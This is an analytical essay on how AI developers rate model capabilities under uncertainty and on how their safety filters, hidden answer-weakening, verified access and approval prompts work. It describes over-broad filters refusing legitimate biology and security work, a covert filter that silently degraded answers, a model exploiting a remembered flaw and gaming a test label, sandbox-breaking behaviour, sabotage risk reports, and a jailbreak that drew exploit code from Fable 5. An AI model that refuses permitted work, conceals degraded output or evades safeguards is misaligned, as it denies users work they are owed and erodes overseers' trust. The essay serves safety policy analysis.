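OpenAI's Preparedness Framework calls for safeguards at two levels, High and Critical. A model is High in biology if it could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. In June 2025, company executives said they expected upcoming models to reach that level, Fortune (2025) reported. OpenAI gave the rating to ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that can operate a computer, in July and to GPT-5 in August. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the company had no definitive evidence that GPT-5 could give a novice this kind of help but chose to take precautions.

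OpenAI has published its reasoning for cybersecurity in more detail. A model counts as High in this area if it removes the bottlenecks that keep attackers from scaling up, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. OpenAI studied past incidents that caused severe harm and concluded that each had required three skills: discovering advanced exploits, running an attack from start to finish, and working consistently. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) pairs each skill with a test: a set of professional hacking puzzles, a simulated network to break into, and a collection of real flaws in web applications.

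A model with High ability should pass all three tests, so failing any one rules High out. GPT-5.2-Codex was not consistent enough to pass all three, so it was not rated High. GPT-5.3-Codex passed them all in February 2026. That did not show High ability, because the puzzles follow scripted attack paths, the web flaws are only one kind of flaw, and the simulated network has no defenders. OpenAI calls success on all three "necessary but not sufficient", but it could no longer rule High out, so it applied the safeguards.

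The High safeguards cover more models when the company has to rule the ability out than when it has to prove a crossing. They apply to every model that passes the tests, not only to those shown to have the ability.

A covered model can score only slightly higher than an uncovered one. On the web-flaw test, which OpenAI uses to measure consistency, GPT-5.3-Codex scored 90% and its predecessor 87%. The gap is about three runs out of 102, since each of the 34 challenges was run three times.

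Later ratings extended the safeguards to more of the product line. OpenAI first gave the High rating to one of its fast "Instant" models in May 2026, according to its *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026). In July, it gave the rating to all three models in a family, including the cheapest, according to its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026).

| Model | Date | Domain | Level | Stated ground |
|---|---|---|---|---|
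| ChatGPT agent | July 2025 | Biology | High | Precaution |
| GPT-5 (reasoning version) | August 2025 | Biology | High | Precaution, "similarly to ChatGPT agent"; no definitive evidence |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | February 2026 | Cyber | High | Passed all three tests; cannot rule it out |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | March 2026 | Cyber | High | Same treatment as GPT-5.3-Codex |
| GPT-5.5 Instant | May 2026 | Cyber and biology | High | Treated as High, the first Instant model to be |
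| GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra and Luna | July 2026 | Cyber and biology | High | Treated as High |
| Astra, before release | August 2026 | Cyber | Critical | Cannot rule it out |
| GPT-6 Astra, at release | September 2026 | Cyber | Critical | Meets the threshold |
| GPT-6 Sol and Luna | September 2026 | Cyber and biology | High | Same ratings as their GPT-5.6 predecessors |

In biology, OpenAI soon began justifying new models' ratings by pointing to the ratings of earlier ones. It based GPT-5's rating partly on ChatGPT agent's, GPT-5.3-Codex's on the rest of the GPT-5 series, and GPT-5.4's on GPT-5.2's. Once a company has declined to rule out an ability for one model, the next model starts with the same rating, and someone would have to make a case for removing it.

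High capability appears to be hard to rule out in biology. GPT-6 Sol beat OpenAI's High mark on two of four biology tests, including virology troubleshooting, where it scored 50.6% against a mark of 31%. It missed the other two, one of them narrowly (79.2% against 80%). GPT-6 Luna, the smaller model, also passed two and missed two. OpenAI rated both models High. In cybersecurity, failing a single test had been enough to keep GPT-5.2-Codex from being rated High, so OpenAI evidently applies a stricter standard for ruling it out in biology. That may be justified because biological attacks could be more severe, but someone who saw only the rating would not know that the standard differed.

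OpenAI also counts a model's refusal to answer a test question as evidence of ability, scoring it as a success for these ratings. This choice can matter, because GPT-5.2 Thinking refused or gave a deliberately limited answer on 30% of questions in one biology test. If refusals were scored as failures, a model could look less capable only because it had been trained to refuse more often.

### Tests that stop ruling anything out

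A test can only rule out an ability if some models fail it. As an invented example, suppose a company puts the chance that a new model has an ability at 30%, and 99% of models with the ability pass a test for it. If only 20% of models without the ability also pass, a pass raises the chance to 68%. If 95% of models without it pass, a pass raises the chance to just 31%, so the company learns almost nothing. Researchers call a test saturated when the best models all score near the top.

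Anthropic has had difficulty ruling out a threshold called AI R&D-4, which covers models that can fully automate the work of an entry-level AI researcher. In February 2026 it determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, but said that confidently ruling this out was becoming "increasingly difficult" and required more subjective judgments than it would like. According to the model's system card, quoted by lifearchitect (2026) in *The Memo*, Opus 4.6 had saturated most of the automated tests, so they no longer helped to rule the ability out. Estimates of how much the model raised productivity ran from 30% to 700%, with a median of 100%, a range consistent with either a useful assistant or a replacement for some of the staff.

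Anthropic had already prepared a way to avoid this question. When it launched Opus 4.5, it committed to writing a sabotage risk report for every future frontier model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5. Such a report argues that the model's own actions are unlikely to contribute to a catastrophe. Anthropic's policy required this argument only for models that had crossed AI R&D-4, but Opus 4.6 got a report without crossing it. To decide whether a report was needed, Anthropic now had to judge whether a model was clearly stronger than Opus 4.5, not whether it could replace a junior researcher. That is far easier to judge, and the answer will be yes for almost every later flagship. The AI R&D domain still has a limit. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.6 first described the commitment as covering "all future models" above Opus 4.5's level, and the company corrected this within days to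 "all future frontier models".

A written argument may be no more reliable than the test it replaces. METR (2026) reviewed the Opus 4.6 sabotage report and agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible, but found several of the supporting claims weak. The reviewers said they would have been less confident if the model had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. That evidence becomes available only after release, so it can't inform the decision to release. A separate METR assessment, *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported its claim of very low risk.

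### What harder tests settled about Astra

Saturation is not permanent, and a company can learn more by continuing to test, as OpenAI did with its unreleased model Astra. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber ability in Astra. A Critical model can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended real systems without human help, or can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a broad goal. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the evaluations were only days old and the company had reached its conclusion the night before the announcement.

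OpenAI introduced safeguards before the finding. It paused internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements, isolated its testing environments, strengthened the protection of the weights and began monitoring every use of Astra as an agent.

OpenAI then looked for tests that Astra could fail. Astra scored 100% on one public benchmark, ExploitBench, even at its lowest reasoning effort, though some of that score may have come from memory. In one task it failed to exploit the assigned flaw, but recalled a different published one and broke in through that. OpenAI therefore built a version of the benchmark from 20 serious flaws disclosed after Astra's knowledge cutoff, and Astra did far better on it than its predecessor.

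The strongest evidence came from real software. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes experts who supervised the model for safety but could not give it ideas or steer its research. Astra broke out of a well-defended browser after 29 hours. The experts found that this build of the browser lacked some of the public release's protections, so they asked Astra to adapt its attack, which took another 12 hours. Astra gained full control of a hardened operating system within 12 hours.

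On September 1, OpenAI changed its position on Astra from "cannot rule out" to "meets". It also judged that its new safeguards reduced the risk enough for release, and it released Astra two days later, initially limiting the most advanced cyber capabilities to a group of testers. The finding still involved judgment. In tests by Irregular, an outside security lab, Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges on real software and hardware, against 34 for the previous model, but did not successfully attack a fully hardened target. OpenAI's definition also refers to "many" hardened systems, and its two detailed demonstrations are weak evidence for "many", though they are a much better basis for a rating than saturated puzzles.

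The harder tests could also clear a model. On the benchmark of recent flaws, GPT-6 Sol succeeded in at most 5.5% of attempts and GPT-6 Luna in none, and OpenAI placed both below Critical. In biology, Astra stayed under the Critical mark on all four new tests. On one, which asks a model to predict how proteins function, it scored 0.40 against a mark of 0.60. OpenAI admits that such marks are hard to set, and based several partly on a survey of 14 outside experts.

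New tests can also have flaws of their own. OpenAI retired an older biology test after finding that some versions of the model had learned, from a label in the test's software, that each question had a single right answer.

OpenAI has so far ruled out High ability in AI self-improvement for all its models, including Astra. Astra solved 78% of 41 real bugs from the company's own research experiments, each of which had taken experienced staff hours or days to fix. That score is below OpenAI's mark for High. Companies define these research thresholds differently, so Anthropic's difficulty in February and OpenAI's confidence in September don't contradict each other. But the comparison shows that a company can still rule out an ability when its tests are hard enough to leave room for higher scores.

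### Small and specialised models

Some new models are less capable than the last, and companies release many that are deliberately smaller. Claude Sonnet 4 improved on 3.7 Sonnet but, in Anthropic's judgment, did not approach the ASL-3 threshold. Five months later Anthropic released its small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, under ASL-2, although both of its larger lines were by then under ASL-3. A threshold can therefore cover all of a company's flagship models without covering the rest of its range.

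The separation may not last long. At OpenAI, an Instant model received the High rating in biology nine months after GPT-5's reasoning version did. The same Instant model received the High rating in cybersecurity three months after GPT-5.3-Codex did. By July 2026, OpenAI's cheapest new model had both ratings. Better training methods and distillation let small models match last year's frontier models, while the threshold stays the same.

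A company can improve one ability in a specialised model and leave the others largely unchanged. OpenAI trained GPT-Rosalind-5.5, a model for drug discovery and other life science research, from GPT-5.5 and found its other abilities comparable to the original's. OpenAI reported that the model met the High threshold for biology but not the Critical one. A year earlier, it had given GPT-5 the same High rating as a precaution, because it had not ruled out that the model met the threshold.

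Even a new flagship model can score lower than its predecessor on some tests. On an older test of designing DNA sequences, Astra scored 11.3% and its predecessor 13.7%. The claim that new models are at least as capable as their predecessors therefore holds overall, but not on every test. A safety committee considers the overall picture and is unlikely to lower a flagship's rating because of one weaker score.

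### Google's earlier alarm

Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, handles the same uncertainty with separate alert thresholds, set below its critical capability levels. In 2025 Gemini 2.5 Pro reached the alert threshold for cyberattacks, and Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, a version that reasons for longer, reached the one for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Neither alert was a finding that the model had reached the critical level.

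An alert lets a company begin preparing without changing what "reached" means. OpenAI's High rating covers both models that meet the definition and models that might, so readers must check the system card to find out which applies. Google's arrangement keeps the two cases separate, but an alert protects people only if the company acts on it.

### A restriction on some users that reached all of them

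The same problem can arise when a government rule depends on facts about people instead of models. On June 12, 2026, the US government applied export controls to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two models Anthropic had released three days earlier. The order took effect immediately and required Anthropic to restrict access for foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and general access to Fable 5 returned the next day, 19 days after the order.

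The order named only foreign nationals, but every user lost access. An American in Ohio was cut off because Anthropic could not rule out that the account belonged to a foreign national, much as a harmless model gets ASL-3 protections because nobody can show that it is harmless. But a passport establishes a person's nationality, so with working identity checks and some notice, Anthropic could have applied the order to roughly the people it named. No comparable document establishes whether a model can help build a weapon.

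It was easier to give access to known customers. Anthropic restored Mythos 5 to a set of US organisations after the government approved this on June 26, several days before the public got Fable 5 back. OpenAI first released GPT-5.6 to a small group of trusted partners at the government's request, and had told officials about their participation. Under both arrangements, nobody has access until somebody has approved them, which reverses the default.

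The order also responded to doubt about what Fable 5 could do. Researchers at Amazon had found a way around its safeguards and got it to identify software flaws and, in one case, write code to exploit one. Anthropic later tested less capable models, including some from competitors, on the same flaws. Many of them found the flaws, and every model it tested could produce the exploit. If Anthropic is right, the controls covered all users of two models because of something that users of many other models could also do.

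### What early protection costs

Acting on doubt puts stronger safeguards in place sooner. OpenAI took 25 days to move from "cannot rule out" to "meets" on Astra. Under a rule that required proof, the company could have used a model with Critical cyber ability under weaker controls during that time. This is only one case, and the doubt turned out to be justified. Nobody has published a comparable case in which later tests cleared a flagship model and the company removed its safeguards, so readers can't tell from the public record how often precaution was unnecessary.

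Treating a limit as crossed when it cannot be ruled out also spares companies some pointless disputes. Three runs on a test of web flaws are a poor basis for deciding whether a model needs protection, and a committee that treats doubt as sufficient doesn't have to pretend they settle the question. The rule also puts the burden of proof on the company, which has the most to gain from a low rating. Collman and colleagues argue that competition gives AI companies a strong incentive to avoid honest risk assessments. If uncertainty leads to more safeguards, a company can't benefit from testing too little.

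Companies have a weaker incentive in the other direction, to accept the safeguards without finding out whether a model needs them. A company that already runs classifiers on one model can extend them to the next at relatively little cost, whereas a good biology test may need unpublished laboratory data and a panel of experts. Accepting the safeguards is then cheaper than testing. It is also less embarrassing for a company to say it cannot rule out that its product can help a novice make a pathogen than to confirm that it can.

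The same rating can also cover models with different capabilities. GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna are both rated High in cybersecurity, but Sol scores 81.7% on ExploitBench and Luna 43.4%. OpenAI can partly make up for this by varying the safeguards within a rating, as it did for GPT-5.6, when it adapted them to each model's capability profile. But outsiders who see only the rating can't tell a model that met the definition from one that might meet it, unless the company also publishes its reason for the rating.

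When every model is rated High, developers have to use the next level up to tell them apart. Anthropic had to rule out the need for ASL-4 before it could release Opus 4 under ASL-3, and Critical now separates Astra from Sol and Luna. This works as long as there is a next level with tests that some models fail. OpenAI's framework has nothing above Critical, so if Astra's successors all get that rating too, OpenAI will have no higher level to separate them.

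## Safety filters that block most of a subject

Once a company treats a model as able to help build a weapon, it must decide which questions the model may still answer. The threshold applies to the whole model, but a subject filter can be far narrower because it judges one request at a time. Anthropic intended its first such filters to be narrow, but in June 2026 it released Claude Fable 5 with a filter that, by design, blocked nearly every question about biology.

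### From written rules to a blocked request

A filter starts as a list of rules, which Anthropic calls the classifier's constitution, and the company's staff turn those rules into training examples. For its May 2025 filters, Anthropic used synthetic examples of harmful and harmless requests and answers. The classifier learns from such examples to score new text by how closely it resembles the harmful ones. The company picks a cut-off, and the classifier blocks any text that scores above it.

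Coverage can widen at any of these stages. Suppose the rules forbid help with making viruses spread more easily, and the harmful examples all name viruses while the harmless ones are mostly about cooking and tax. The classifier may learn to flag any text that names a virus. It would then give a nurse's question about flu vaccines a high score, even though the written rules allow it. The company can also widen coverage across the whole subject without retraining, by lowering the cut-off score.

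When a safety filter triggers, it can affect later answers too. In Anthropic's apps, a less capable fallback model then answers the rest of the conversation unless the user switches back, according to Anthropic's help page. The filter may trigger again after the user switches back, because it also reads earlier messages, including the one that first triggered it. There is no fallback for requests that try to extract the model's reasoning, or for programmers who use the model through Anthropic's API, its interface for other software, until they configure one.

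Anthropic charges for requests that its biology filter blocks before the model has written anything, and it charges separately for the weaker model's answer. It does this to discourage coordinated attacks on its filters, and justifies it by saying that biology is among the categories where its false-positive rates are lowest. But the company doesn't define a block on an honest virologist's question as a false positive, so the virologist can pay for both the blocked request and the weaker model's answer without the block counting toward the error rate.

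### The safety margin

Anthropic sorts security requests into four bands. The first covers clearly harmful requests, such as building a chain of software exploits. The second covers ambiguous requests, such as finding security flaws, which both attackers and defenders need to do. The third covers requests that are probably harmless but have a small chance of being harmful, and the fourth covers requests that are plainly fine. The third band is the safety margin, which a company deliberately sets its classifier to block.

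The margin allows for classifier mistakes, so a harmful request that looks somewhat more innocent than it is is still blocked. The margin also limits some jailbreaks, which are techniques for getting past a model's safeguards. If a jailbreak lowers a request's score only slightly, the attacker can get answers only to requests in the margin, and those are of little use for an attack. Anthropic calls these jailbreaks minor. It distinguishes them from narrow harmful jailbreaks, which unlock one dangerous behaviour, and universal ones, which unlock a whole class. It classed the jailbreaks reported for Fable 5 by the end of June as minor.

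Each step that widens the margin tends to block more harmless requests than the last. In an invented example, scores run from 0 to 100, harmful requests mostly score above 80, and harmless requests cluster at the low end. Moving the cut-off from 80 to 50 might block 3% of all biology questions, and moving it from 50 to 20 might block another 40%. For Fable 5, Anthropic made the margin much larger than in any earlier launch, so a request had to look "very clearly safe" to pass.

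### How the biology filter grew

The filters that Anthropic switched on with its ASL-3 protections in May 2025 were meant to block "a narrow class of harmful CBRN information" (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear). They targeted long, end-to-end help with a weapon. They were not meant to block single facts that anyone can look up, such as the chemical formula for sarin, though Anthropic accepted that they might sometimes do so. The company expected refusals only on a very narrow set of topics.

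Anthropic's *Understanding Sonnet 4.5's safety filters*, a help page for a model released that autumn, gives users broader advice. It suggests that people whose application doesn't need biological or chemical information rephrase their requests to avoid those topics when possible. The filter itself may still have been narrow, but Anthropic evidently expects it to flag some harmless requests about biology and chemistry.

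When Fable 5 launched on June 9, 2026, Anthropic said it was no longer certain that blocking a narrow set of weapons questions was enough. It had become concerned about well-resourced groups seeking help with highly risky research, and its models had become better at real scientific work. One test asked models to predict how genetic changes would affect the assembly of a virus's outer shell, using unpublished data from a gene therapy company. Anthropic's models beat specialised protein models, even though it had not trained them for this task. The same skill is useful for delivering gene therapies and for designing dangerous viruses. For the time being, Anthropic made most biology and chemistry requests fall back to Claude Opus 4.8.

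The security filter was also broad. Rob T. Lee, chief of research at the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, told the trade publication CSO that during his first tests the filter sent his routine incident response and basic forensic work to Opus 4.8. Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who had just joined Anthropic, called the safeguards "a little too trigger-happy for launch".

Anthropic broadened the filter before narrowing it. Fable 5 returned on July 1, after the export order, with a new security classifier that blocked the Amazon researchers' bypass in over 99% of cases. The classifier also flagged harmless requests more often during ordinary coding and debugging. Anthropic acknowledged this increase but did not quantify it.

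Anthropic began to narrow the biology filter in August. Over several weeks, staff rewrote the constitution with detailed exemptions for harmless uses, asked internal and external experts for comments, made new training data and retrained the classifier. They checked that it still generally flagged harmful and dual-use research content. Biology fallbacks fell by about 85% in the company's tests. Everyday health questions, lab results and schoolwork then mostly got through, but requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to a weaker model, by then Opus 5.

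Two more versions followed. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, the September 1 launch post, reports that the new security filter produced 60% fewer false positives. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that early tests of Fable 5.2 in November showed about 55% fewer blocks than Fable 5.1. Five months after launch, the filter was much better at recognising ordinary health and coding questions, but it still blocked most biology research tasks, so professional biologists could not rely on the model.

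### What each percentage counts

These figures look like a steady series, but they have different denominators, so they don't combine into one trend.

| Date (2026) | Published figure | Counted over | What it leaves unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 9 | Fallback in under 5% | All sessions, in early data | The share of biology or security sessions affected |
| July 1 | Over 99% blocked | Uses of one reported bypass | How many more harmless coding requests the filter stops |
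| August 7 | About 85% fewer | Biology fallbacks before the update, in company tests | The share of biology questions blocked before and after |
| September 1 | 60% fewer | Security false positives under the earlier filter | How much of the fall comes from a change in the rules |
| September 1 | About 60% fewer | Security interventions per Claude Code session | The number per session, before or after |
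| November 9 | About 55% fewer (security 60%, biology 40%) | Blocks by Fable 5.1, in early testing on three products | The share of requests blocked in either subject |

The 5% figure appeared on launch day, so it comes from people who had early access to the model. If nearly every biology question triggered a fallback and fewer than 5% of sessions had one, then fewer than about 5% of those sessions included a biology question. The public may ask health questions more often than early testers do.

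Anthropic has described the 85% reduction in two ways. In August, it applied the figure to biology-related fallbacks as a whole, and in September to harmless requests about elementary biology and medicine. The difference matters a great deal to researchers. Take 1,000 biology questions, 800 of them elementary and 200 about research, and suppose the launch filter blocked 95% of each kind. If all blocks fall by 85%, about 143 remain, so 14% of the questions are still blocked. If only the elementary blocks fall by 85%, 114 of those remain along with all 190 research blocks, so 30% of the questions are still blocked. In a laboratory where 900 of the 1,000 questions concern research, 87% would still be blocked under the second reading.

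Anthropic kept blocking research questions, so both descriptions can be true only if those questions caused very few of the fallbacks in its tests. That may well be the case, because many more people ask about symptoms than about viral shells. For the same reason, an average over all users will barely reflect what happens to biologists.

The 60% figures for Fable 5.1 are hard to interpret for a different reason. Anthropic attributes part of the fall to a new rule that lets the model look for flaws in source code, though not write exploits for them. If the company judged the old filter by the new rules, some blocks that were correct when they were made would count as false positives, and the improvement would look larger.

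The 60% cut in false positives is relative to "the previous safeguards on Fable 5", which may mean the July filter. That filter fired more often than the launch filter. If it had produced 50% more false positives, a 60% cut would leave them 40% below the launch level (1.5 × 0.4 = 0.6). The Fable 5.1 system card confirms that false positives are lower than at launch, but adds that the filter is still more likely to fire than the one on Claude Opus 5.

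In the November figures, security blocks fell by about 60%, biology blocks by about 40% and all blocks by about 55%. If other categories were negligible, security accounted for about three quarters of Fable 5.1's blocks (0.75 × 60% + 0.25 × 40% = 55%). The inputs are rounded, so the true share could be quite different, but by autumn the typical blocked user was probably a programmer.

Claude Mythos 5.1 is Fable 5.1 with looser safeguards for vetted users, so comparing their scores on the same benchmark shows how the general-access filters affect performance. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of agents working at a command line, Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9% and Fable 5.1 scored 55.8%. In a footnote, Anthropic attributes the gap to tasks on which its "earlier, less precise cyber safeguards intervened". The software blogger paddo (2026), in *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, describes the benchmark's 66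 tasks as scientific and engineering work that involves no security.

The gap is three or four tasks. Each score has a standard error of about two points, so the gap is less than twice the standard error of the difference, and its size is uncertain. The gap also doesn't measure how often the filter fired, because the score didn't change if the filter handed a task to Opus 4.8 and Opus 4.8 solved it.

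### A filter that users could not see

Fable 5 also launched with a filter that really was narrow. It applied to requests for help with developing frontier language models, such as building the infrastructure that trains them. When it fired, Fable 5 gave a deliberately weakened answer without telling the user, rather than handing the request to another model. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, by thezvi, quotes the system card's list of methods, which include changing the user's prompt and using "steering vectors" to push the model's internal activity in a chosen direction.

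Anthropic estimated that the filter would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. It may have affected a much larger share of those organisations' requests. If they produced 0.1% of all traffic and nearly all the affected requests, the filter would affect about 30% of their requests. If they were heavy users who produced 1% of traffic, it would affect about 3%.

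Researchers objected within hours. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, wrote in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* that the visible filters seemed "quite sensitive" but that Anthropic was within its rights to use them. He considered the hidden filter the damaging part. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that some of the criticism came from AI safety experts who usually side with the company. Anthropic reversed the policy the day after launch and apologised. Flagged requests would now visibly fall back to Opus 4.8.

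The programmer Willison (2026) reproduced Anthropic's explanation for hiding the filter. People can probe a visible safeguard until they find a way around it, so it takes time to make one robust enough. They won't probe a safeguard they don't know about, so Anthropic could aim a hidden one more narrowly and release it quickly with very few false positives. A company spokesperson warned that users might see more false positives as Anthropic refined its filters.

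Making the filter visible was worth that drawback. With a hidden filter, an engineer who received slightly worse training code would have had no reason to report it, so Anthropic would have learned little about its own mistakes. The harm also extended well beyond the 0.03% of traffic that was filtered. Because nothing marked the other 99.97% as unfiltered, anyone doing machine learning with Fable 5 had to wonder whether the filter had caused a poor answer.

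### Why one chance in a million can be enough

Anthropic defended its wide biology filter by arguing that misuse could be catastrophic, whereas a false positive is frustrating. The argument follows the same rule as the decision to protect a whole model, applied to a single request. Let p be the chance that the request is harmful, B the cost of blocking a harmless request, and H the cost of answering a harmful one. Blocking is the cheaper choice when

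p > B / (B + H)

For a single request, B is tiny. If H is a million times B, the cut-off is about one in a million.

A ratio of a million is plausible. Suppose blocking a question wastes a dollar's worth of the user's time, a biological attack would do $100 billion of damage, and one dangerous answer raises the attack's chance of success by one in 100,000. The expected harm from that answer is then a million dollars. These inputs are all invented, and changing any of them by a factor of ten changes the cut-off by about as much.

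A cut-off this low catches ordinary questions because their content rarely shows that the risk is below it. Suppose that one biology question in 100,000 comes from somebody planning harm. The average biology question is then ten times over the cut-off before the filter considers its content. A question gets through only if people planning harm ask that kind of question at most a tenth as often as everyone else does. "How do viruses enter cells?" would be caught, because would-be attackers have to learn the basics too. Only questions with little bearing on a weapon, such as one about a cholesterol result, are likely to pass, and then only if the filter can recognise them.

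A filter that is better at recognizing harmful questions covers fewer questions overall, even if B and H stay the same. Suppose 100 of ten million biology questions come from people planning harm, and two filters each sort the questions into an ordinary-looking group and a research-like group.

| Filter and group (invented numbers) | Questions | Harmful | Harmful per million | At a cut-off of one per million |
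|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruder filter, ordinary-looking | 8 million | 20 | 2.5 | Block |
| Cruder filter, research-like | 2 million | 80 | 40 | Block |
| Better filter, ordinary-looking | 8 million | 4 | 0.5 | Allow |
| Better filter, research-like | 2 million | 96 | 48 | Block |

The cruder filter leaves 20 harmful questions in the ordinary-looking group, which is too many, so the rule blocks everything and coverage is 100%. The better filter moves 16 of those 20 to the other group. The ordinary-looking group is then safe enough to allow with the same tolerance for risk, and coverage drops to 20%.

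Something like this probably happened in August, when Anthropic retrained the classifier without changing its view of the danger. Fable 5.1 is similar. Anthropic chose a wider safety margin for it because the model was better at hacking, but there were still fewer false positives than at Fable 5's launch.

In the table, the cruder filter lets no harmful questions through and the better one lets through four, a drawback that announcements of narrower filters tend to leave out. Under the rule the change is still worthwhile, because four misses are as bad as four million blocked questions and the change unblocks eight million. But a company that describes a narrowed filter as equally robust, as Anthropic did with Fable 5.2, is claiming more than the rule requires. Tests against known attacks can support that claim, but they can't establish it for attacks that nobody has tried.

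Fallbacks reduce B, the inconvenience of each block, and so lower the cut-off for blocking. If an answer from Opus 5 removes nine tenths of that inconvenience, the cut-off falls to about one in ten million. Even the better filter's ordinary-looking group, at 0.5 per million, is then worth blocking. Fallbacks can therefore justify blocking more requests, which may partly explain why Anthropic was willing to block a whole subject when it could offer a good substitute.

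Nobody can apply the rule exactly, so it is most useful for showing which quantities matter. Harmful requests are too rare for a classifier to learn the difference between one in a million and one in ten million from real cases. If H is large enough, the rule justifies blocking questions about gardening, because gardening involves fertiliser. A company that reasons this way has to defend its estimate of H, because the result depends mostly on that number.

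### Harm that other models would do anyway

Some critics say companies set H too high, because it should count only the help that the requester couldn't get elsewhere. Blocking an answer on Fable 5 prevents nothing if a weaker model, or a competitor's, would give the same one. If nine tenths of the help is available from other models, the cut-off rises from one in a million to about ten in a million. In the example above, even the cruder filter can then let the ordinary-looking group through, which reduces coverage from 100% to 20% without retraining.

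Anthropic largely accepts the principle. It says the ultimate goal of its security classifiers is to prevent "uniquely dangerous behaviors", and its proposed scale for jailbreak severity gives a low score to jailbreaks that unlock only what existing tools already offer. By that standard, the July filter is hard to justify. Anthropic's own tests had shown that weaker models could find the flaws described in the Amazon report, and it described the work as routine defence. It still trained a classifier to block the technique, which caused more false alarms for programmers. It probably did so because the government had taken the model off the market over that report and Anthropic needed to get it back.

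The objection is weaker in biology. Anthropic's assessments found that Fable 5 could give a malicious user significant help that wasn't available anywhere else, and it outperformed specialised tools in the viral shell test. But as other developers catch up, a filter on Fable 5 will prevent less additional harm, and the case for a wide margin will weaken. A company that wants to keep a wide filter should therefore have to justify it again with each generation of models.

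### Defenders, and users who leave

The formula treats B as the same small cost for everyone, but a security filter most often stops security professionals, as it did with Rob T. Lee's tasks. Someone investigating a break-in has to read malicious code, work out how the attacker got in and check whether the same route is still open, and those requests read much like an attacker's. If the filter slows the investigation while the intruder is still inside the network, the cost is far more than a dollar's worth of time, because it includes damage from the attack, the kind of harm the filter is meant to prevent.

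So B and H are closer together in security than in biology, and the cut-off should be higher. Anthropic has moved in that direction. Since September, anyone has been able to use Fable to look for flaws in source code, but requests for penetration testing (authorised attacks on a system to find its weaknesses), exploit writing and scans of compiled programs still go to Opus models. Anthropic's help page still tells people doing routine security work to expect high fallback rates.

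Users can also leave. Joseph Perla, who founded a company that routes requests among AI models, told Axios (*Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards*, 2026) that his customers wanted to depend less on Claude, partly because of these interventions. A filter cannot stop someone who has switched to a model without one, but an attacker who switches to a weaker model gets weaker help, which is also what a fallback is designed to achieve. The greater loss is that honest specialists are the most likely to leave, because the filter interrupts them the most, and their complaints would show Anthropic where the filter is wrong. Perla's remark is one businessman's impression, and how many users have left is unknown.

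### Releasing early with a wide filter

Anthropic's main defence of the launch filter is that waiting for a precise biology classifier would have delayed Fable 5 by weeks or months. That estimate looks fair, since the retrained classifier arrived 59 days after launch. In the meantime, people outside biology could use Fable 5, except during the 19 days of the export order. Biologists got answers from Opus, as they would have if Anthropic had held Fable 5 back.

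This is a good argument for a temporary filter. Compared with a delay, the filter left people worse off only through frustration and, for some customers, the cost of blocked requests. But a delay wasn't the only alternative. Anthropic could also have opened its access programme for biologists on launch day, which would have spared at least some of them the blocks. The argument also weakens with time. The release schedule can explain two months of excess caution, but blocks on professional research that remain after five months reflect a decision about who should have the capability.

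### Verified access as an exemption

The usual remedy for specialists is a verified-access programme, in which a company checks who a user is and then relaxes the filter. This exemption works because knowing who is asking gives the company evidence that the question alone can't. A question about viral shells might come from a dangerous person 40 times in a million across the general public, but only once in ten million among vetted staff of known laboratories. With a cut-off of one in a million, the company could answer the laboratory staff but not the general public.

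For security work, when requests to GPT-5.3-Codex appear risky, OpenAI reroutes them to a less capable model. It also runs a trusted-access programme for people with a legitimate need. Anthropic has separate programmes for security and the life sciences, which give access to Mythos, the version of each model with looser filters. A vetted biologist gets a looser biology filter, while the other safeguards stay in place.

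Specialists had to wait for these exemptions. Anthropic said on June 9 that some biomedical researchers could join its biology programme "in the coming weeks". Twelve weeks later, the programme had enrolled its first participants, in partnership with the US government, and Mythos 5.1 was open only to a set of US organisations. The security programme then offered looser filters on Opus and Sonnet models, but not yet on Mythos. By November, organisations in both fields could apply for Mythos 5.2, and Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the programmes as "recently expanded".

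An exemption that few people hold hardly changes how much a filter blocks. If a filter blocks 95% of research questions and verified users send 5% of the blocked ones, exempting those users still leaves about 90% of all research questions blocked. The filter would probably still apply to graduate students, independent researchers, small firms with nobody to handle the paperwork, and scientists outside the United States, even if the programme's written terms are generous.

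Verification has its own risks. An attacker can steal a verified account, and a vetted scientist who intends harm has the training to use the answers. Both become more likely as a company admits more people. The company also learns who is doing sensitive research, and a programme run with a government may give officials some say over which laboratories get the best tools.

Anthropic avoids part of this problem in security by restricting the task instead of vetting the user. Its Claude Security product uses Mythos 5.2 to scan customers' code for flaws and track whether the customers fix them. According to Pogorelec, Claude Enterprise customers can use the product without joining the verification programme. They get the stronger model's findings but can't ask it for anything else.

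## Approval prompts and the exceptions to them

Subject filters screen what a user asks for. Coding agents need a further check because one harmless request, such as fixing a failing test, can lead to hundreds of actions that the user never specified. The oldest check is to ask the user for approval before each action. Claude Code required approval for almost every command and file change, and many users then wrote exceptions for almost all of them.

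### Asking before every command

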